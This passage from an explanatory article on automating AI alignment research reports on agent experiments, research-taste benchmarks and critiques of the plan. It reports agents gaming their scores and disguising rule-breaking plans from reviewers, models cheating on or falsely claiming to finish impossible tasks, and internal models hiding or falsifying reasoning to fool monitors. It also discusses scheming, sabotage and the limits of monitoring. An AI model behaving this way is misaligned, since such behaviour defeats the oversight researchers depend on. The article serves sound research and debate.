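But the people had to submit a finished plan without seeing how it performed, while the agents got a score after every attempt. The scoring heavily penalizes first drafts, because the total is zero if any one benchmark fails to improve. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. For these reasons, the authors said they did not consider this a direct comparison.

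Anthropic also publicised a comparison for deception, in which the agents closed 85% of the gap and people closed 20%. The first number averages the best method from each of several runs, while the second averages all six human ideas. The best human idea and the best agent method for deception were similar, in that both train the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives without pressure. The agents could keep refining their method, and that may explain more of their lead than better ideas do.

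### Who should choose the starting point

The two studies seem to disagree about whether people should tell agents where to begin. In April, each of the nine agents got a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using tools for examining a model's inner workings or changing how much weight each training example gets. A second team of nine got no suggestions, and its agents soon converged on a few approaches, made slower progress and ended with a lower PGR, though still almost three times the human baseline.

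In August, the researchers gave the agents in 30 runs a human-written idea to start from and let the agents in another 30 choose their own. The two groups did about equally well. Giving each agent in a five-agent team a different human-written idea did not help either. On jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into helping with a harmful request), these teams at first tried a wider range of methods, but the difference disappeared within about 20 attempts.

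The suggestions were of different kinds, which may explain much of the disagreement. A vague direction keeps agents on different approaches and lets them work out what to do, while a detailed plan commits them to something that may not work. During development, the April team gave agents a list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, and this worked much worse than vague directions. The August agents could also drop the human idea after a fair trial, and they could all see which methods ranked highest, so they had good reason to converge.

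The August result is better supported than the April one, with 30 runs on each side against what seems to have been one team on each side. But every August team began with the "librarian" agents' survey of published research, most of it presumably by people, and 98% of the sycophancy methods built on one published technique. As Chen and colleagues pointed out, the experiment tests who should choose the direction and cannot show whether human ideas help.

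### What is left for people

Wen and colleagues wanted agents to take over well-specified problems so that researchers could focus on the "vaguer, riskier bets that most need human judgment". They expected the main bottleneck to move from having and testing ideas to designing evaluations. Chen, Wen and Kirchner divided the work similarly, with a person choosing or building the benchmarks, agents searching for promising methods, and people refining what the agents found.

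This hands over less of the research than Leike wanted in 2023. The agents decide which experiment to run next, but the researchers still decide which problem deserves attention and what would count as solving it, and much of the two teams' effort went into those decisions. For the August study, the researchers read about 25 questions and 25 model responses for each benchmark before including it. The agents have nothing to work towards when a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark.

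The April researchers hoped the agents would find a weak-to-strong method that worked in general. People could then use it to train other agents on work that has no score, such as planning a research project. This form of bootstrapping needs methods that carry over to new tasks much more reliably than the April ones did.

People must also check the results, because some agents in both studies raised their scores illegitimately. In August, the monitoring flagged 39 of 1,601 methods for this.

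To make the checking easier, the August agents had to write a short paper on each method before training. Each paper explained the idea and the reasons for it, cited at least five earlier works, and described the training data and settings. The system then locked the text, so that no one could invent a new rationale once the outcome was known, and published it beside the score. Medical researchers register their trials in advance for a similar reason. A second monitor compared each paper with the code and rejected the paper if the two differed or if it left out details needed to repeat the run.

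These papers make a method easier to understand, but they don't establish that it worked for the reason given. Reading 1,601 of them at ten minutes each would take a person about 267 hours, so in practice people can study only the leading methods closely and must rely on scores and AI monitors for the rest.

Wen and colleagues said they spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them, which supports Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than generation. They did not expect this to last. They wrote that if training rewards agents only for results, the agents will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify, and science will turn into hill-climbing without understanding. They suggested training the agents for legibility, as Kirchner's team had done with school mathematics problems at OpenAI, but did not test this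 on research.

### Whether agents need research taste

Researchers use "taste" to mean a sense of which problems and experiments are worth the effort. It guides the choice of experiments, which Wentworth considered the slow part of research. Wen and colleagues questioned whether agents need taste. They argued that if good taste simply means choosing directions that turn out well, a sufficiently varied set of attempts may substitute for it. Anthropic similarly suggested that agents might "brute force" their way to what a researcher with very good taste would have found.

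This is plausible when an attempt takes two hours and a computer can score it. But when one experiment occupies a large cluster for a month, nobody can run 150 of them to see which works, so choosing the right experiment becomes valuable again.

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured taste by the computing time it saves. They gave AI models and 24 human experts the same eight problems in AI development. Participants only designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote all the code, so programming skill made no difference. If the best expert on a problem needed 40 hours of computing to reach a score and a model needed 20, the model was twice as efficient.

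The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. So on problems with a clear score, the April paper's argument that quantity can replace taste may be unnecessary, because a current model already has that taste.

The result covers only part of what researchers mean by the word. Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems themselves and designed them to be quick to score. When they withheld the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. The drop was in the expected direction, but it was not statistically significant, and the experts had not faced the same handicap. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest experts began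 by measuring how much results varied between identical runs, which Anthropic's Fable 5.1 rarely did.

Jaffe and Sherburn also examined 540 of the models' final submissions for originality and found none with a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions had no new components either.

Models do much worse at judging which safety research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected pairs of research proposals on which experienced safety researchers had a strong preference. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and Opus 5 did little better than the 50% expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about 10 percentage points. The researchers' preferences are also a shaky standard, since agreement among them was only about 53%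 before they discussed the proposals.

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, gave models the research literature as it stood in 2025. They compared more than 90,000 of the models' proposals with what researchers published in 2026, rather than asking for opinions. The proposals matched the published work in broad direction, but much less closely in concrete approach. This comparison measures how well a model anticipates other researchers, so a good idea that nobody else had would count against it.

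Developers could try to train models on such judgements, as they do with tasks that have a score. In a LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one of its creators doubted that this would be straightforward. They said it was unclear how far improvement on one hard-to-verify benchmark would carry over to others, and thought models would already be much stronger if it were easy.

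## Can one model align a stronger one? A first test and the critics

In the main experiments of April and August, the agents trained models much weaker than themselves. Bootstrapping requires weaker models to train stronger ones. Chen and colleagues tried this in a smaller experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model.

### A slightly stronger student

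Anthropic had already trained the early version, or checkpoint, on examples that included alignment-relevant data, but had not yet given it most of the alignment training its released models receive. Sonnet 5 worked on all ten failures at once, since fixing one can make another worse. The researchers let Sonnet 5 write training data but not change the training method, to keep each attempt quick and cheap.

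Petri, the automated audit, scored every attempt. The researchers rejected any attempt that made one of the ten failures significantly worse or made the model refuse more harmless requests. They also rejected any that made the model more likely to recognise a test, because such a model might behave well only while it thinks someone is testing it.

In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions. The best scored 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training. The winning solution used only about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets. Chen and colleagues compared this with the training of Tülu 3, which used roughly 300,000 pairs of better and worse answers, and Llama 2-Chat, which used over 1.4 million human comparisons. The comparison is loose because those datasets also trained the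 models to be more helpful in general.

The experiment shows that a model can quickly find useful corrections for a slightly stronger one. But the two models are very close in ability. Sonnet 5 scores 156 and Opus 4.8 scores 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. A result across one small step in ability is weak evidence about a larger step, or about a long series of small ones. In OpenAI's 2023 experiments, a chain of small steps did not help on the task most like alignment.

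Unlike in the main August study, the same audit both guided the work and measured its results. Sonnet 5 had more than 50 chances to learn what Petri rewards, so the true gap with the released model may be more than seven points. The researchers also did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

Two longer runs show that an audit score can mislead on its own. Chen and colleagues had twelve agents running on Opus 4.8 spend a week on each of two open models, again using Petri to score ten kinds of behaviour together. The scale ran from 0 for the untrained model to 100 for a perfect audit. On the smaller model, GLM-4-32B, the best accepted attempt scored 21.6, while a rejected one scored 48.0. The rejected model had become too reluctant to answer harmless requests, a problem that contributed to 69 of the 73 rejections in that run. The researchers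 caught this side effect because they had expected and measured it, and would have missed one that nobody had thought of.

### Whether the plan is circular

Bootstrapping can look circular. People want AI systems to work out how to align AI, but they can trust the results only if those systems are already aligned or people can check the work.

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, replies that the first automated researcher only has to match the best human researchers, not be superintelligent. He argues that aligning it should be no harder than aligning a superintelligence, and probably much easier. He also argues that people do not need to make every theoretical advance before they build it, just as they would not necessarily have to do a great deal of physics before building an AI that can do physics.

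People may also be able to check the work. Sonnet 5 produced a set of 2,400 examples, which one person could read in 40 hours at a minute each. Crude sabotage would therefore be hard to hide, although a reader could not tell everything that training on the examples would do to a model.

Checking an automated researcher gets harder as it becomes more capable. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes a suspect's alibi partly because it contains more detail than an ordinary person could invent. A superintelligent suspect could invent that much detail, so the same alibi would be much weaker evidence. The circularity objection therefore gets stronger with each generation of automated researchers.

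### Errors that reviewers miss

Much of the worry about circularity is that an AI might be scheming, or secretly and strategically pursuing its own goal. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and two colleagues, all at the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that the plan could fail even if no AI schemes.

In their version of bootstrapping, people and AI agents combine evidence into one estimate of how likely the next generation of agents is to be scheming, and deploy that generation if the risk looks low. The danger is that everyone believes a badly wrong estimate.

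Some of the work behind that estimate is hard to supervise, because there are no clear criteria for success and human judgement is systematically flawed. For example, if a model behaves honestly in a thousand invented scenarios, someone still has to decide how much this shows about how it would behave with real power. Giving it that power to find out would be too dangerous.

In most sciences, later work corrects this kind of misjudgement. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 led them to abandon the idea. But people might deploy a misaligned AI before they discovered their mistake.

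Human researchers make such errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI errors to be harder to spot. If people train agents on human approval, the remaining errors will tend to be ones reviewers overlook. Agents may also make mistakes that a person is unlikely to look for. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it.

Current models also make many cruder errors. According to figures that Bowkis and colleagues collected from the developers, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished such tasks 29% of the time. These failures are fairly easy to catch because someone knows the task is impossible, but in research often nobody knows whether a task can be done.

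Even if each study is sound, people can draw the wrong conclusion from the studies as a whole. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all find the next model safe but rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If the theory is wrong, all ten may be wrong.

Suppose each of three studies has a 10% chance of missing a dangerous model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. Now suppose the studies share an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and that all three miss the model if it is false. Each study can still have a 10% chance of missing the model overall, but the chance that all three miss it is now slightly over 5%, about 50 times higher. Adding seven more such studies would reduce the risk to 1 in 10 billion if the errors were independent, but would leave it at about 5% if all ten shared the assumption.

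In the August study, the agents, the monitor that approved their code and the reviewer that confirmed suspected cheating all ran on Claude Opus 4.8. If that model has a blind spot, all three could share it, and the two checks may then add less protection than they appear to.

Chen and colleagues cite this paper as a reason for starting with measurable failures, where researchers can test a fix on a benchmark instead of relying on a person's fallible judgment. This is a good but partial reply, because people still have to judge whether the benchmark measures the right thing. In August, the best deception method did much better on the benchmarks than in the audit.

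Bowkis and colleagues also suggest ways to make progress. Agents could continue real research projects that were finished after the agents' training data ends, so that only people know the right answer. Or one team could prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team could try to find them with AI help. Such exercises can be scored, so automated researchers could help improve the methods for checking automated research.

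### Research that no experiment can settle

The April team had hoped that a general method of weak-to-strong supervision would let agents work on problems nobody can grade. But Bowkis and colleagues point out that if people can't grade the real task, they can't directly confirm that the training carried over to it.

Carlsmith suggests looking for indirect evidence that a model can be trusted on tasks people can't grade. If people can grade physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third, they can train a model on the first level and test it on the second. Success would give them some reason to trust it on the third. This would not work if the model were deliberately misleading them, and it assumes that the step from the second level to the third resembles the step from the first to the second.

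Carlsmith's wider analysis covers many ways automation could fail. The models might be incapable of top-level alignment research, or they might be capable but sabotage it or hold back their best work. There might be too few good examples and experts to train them, or nobody might do the tedious engineering. People might be unable to recognise good research. Even with a trustworthy automated researcher, they might have too little time or computing power to use it, or the problem might be too hard to solve with any amount of research at the level of top human researchers.

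Good research is much easier to recognise in some fields than others. It is easiest when a score measures progress, as in both of Anthropic's experiments. Ordinary science is harder to judge because someone has to interpret the results, but researchers can test an interpretation with further experiments. Carlsmith thinks much of alignment research is like ordinary science in this way, and is fairly optimistic about automating it. Experiments on AI models are also faster than those in biology, and give researchers unusually good access to what they are studying.

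Carlsmith is more worried about conceptual research, which people have to judge mainly by thinking and arguing about it. Examples include defining what an agent is, working out how a future system might become dangerous, and deciding on an overall safety strategy. Relativity falls outside this category, even though it was a huge conceptual advance, because Einstein's colleagues could check the mathematics and test the predictions. People have a much poorer record in fields such as philosophy and futurism, where disagreements are hard to resolve.

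Carlsmith's answer is to automate the experimental work first and use it to find better ways of judging the conceptual work. For instance, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data. They could then test whether physicists from other fields, who cannot judge string theory well, can reproduce the results with the model's help. Or they could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them.

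This order is sensible, but it does not remove the problem. Carlsmith acknowledges that these experiments are harder to run in fields such as philosophy, which most resemble conceptual alignment research. The case for trusting the first automated researcher is also partly conceptual, since someone has to combine many kinds of evidence into one judgement. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people can do this without a major theoretical breakthrough. Anyone who thinks, as Wentworth does, that the field still lacks its basic definitions has much less reason for optimism.

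Recent measurements support the distinction, although the gap may not last. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score as well as on those with checkable answers (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). But according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both Anthropic teams expected to leave the design of evaluations to people, and for now that looks right.

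### Keeping up with capabilities

Chen and colleagues, including Kirchner, say that automated alignment research could work and still be too slow. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each attempt was quick, but more serious failures may appear only when an AI agent works for days, and researchers may need many such runs to measure them reliably. The team thinks alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get, but does not expect progress to stop.

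*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the AI Security Institute's alignment team, gives a related reason. AI systems learn well from tasks whose outcomes people can observe, and alignment may have few such tasks that are safe to try. A developer who fails to make a model more capable loses some time and money and tries again, but may not get a second try after failing to make a very powerful model safe.

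Capabilities research is already speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises a METR study, which estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times, and METR thought AI's own contribution probably explained most of the increase. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

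Chen and colleagues concede two other weaknesses. Failures that no benchmark measures could become dangerous in a stronger model, including some that seemed too minor in earlier models to measure. The automated researchers might also cheat more skilfully. The August agents made little effort to avoid detection, but eight of the 39 flagged attempts still involved misleading the reviewer by disguising a plan that broke the rules. An agent that optimized harder for its score could tamper with the scoring or report only its lucky runs.

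The monitor that caught these attempts read the agents' written reasoning, including one agent's description of repeated runs as "just a lottery." This kind of monitoring may not work for much longer. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that the companies' most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or falsify it to satisfy monitors. If so, the August safeguards would be least reliable on the most advanced models, where they are most needed.

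### Whether to try at all

Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said that many employees no longer believe the companies can safely release their strongest internal models, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. One researcher said that if developers make models much smarter than people, "they will in fact be able to trick us successfully". Because the sources are anonymous, it is hard to tell how common each view is.

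Some critics outside the companies reject bootstrapping altogether. They object that it applies untested methods to a problem of unknown difficulty, and that failure could kill everyone. They add that the more work people hand over to AI, the harder it becomes to tell whether the plan is working. They also doubt that methods proven on weaker systems would work on a superintelligence, because people cannot predict its properties.

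Carlsmith accepts much of this but still thinks people should try extremely hard to automate alignment research. The alternatives are to hope that the problem is easy or that powerful AI is a long way off, to slow or pause development worldwide for a long time, or to use AI to develop computer emulations of human brains, which could then do the research quickly. Carlsmith thinks it would be unwise to count on any of them. Even automation that falls short could produce evidence of danger, which might persuade people to slow down.

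The disagreement depends heavily on whether a long pause is achievable. With a long pause, people could do much more of the research themselves and would have less reason to rely on AI systems they don't understand. Without one, if AI speeds up only capabilities research, human alignment researchers will fall further behind. Carlsmith wants extra time even if automation succeeds, because doing alignment research in a hurry while AI rapidly improves itself would be very dangerous.

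OpenAI told Mills that its new safety requirements could delay releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down even if that hurt the company. Employees have also debated keeping the strongest models for internal use only. That would protect the public from some misuse, but Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A company could still use its strongest models for bootstrapping, in which they help build the next ones.
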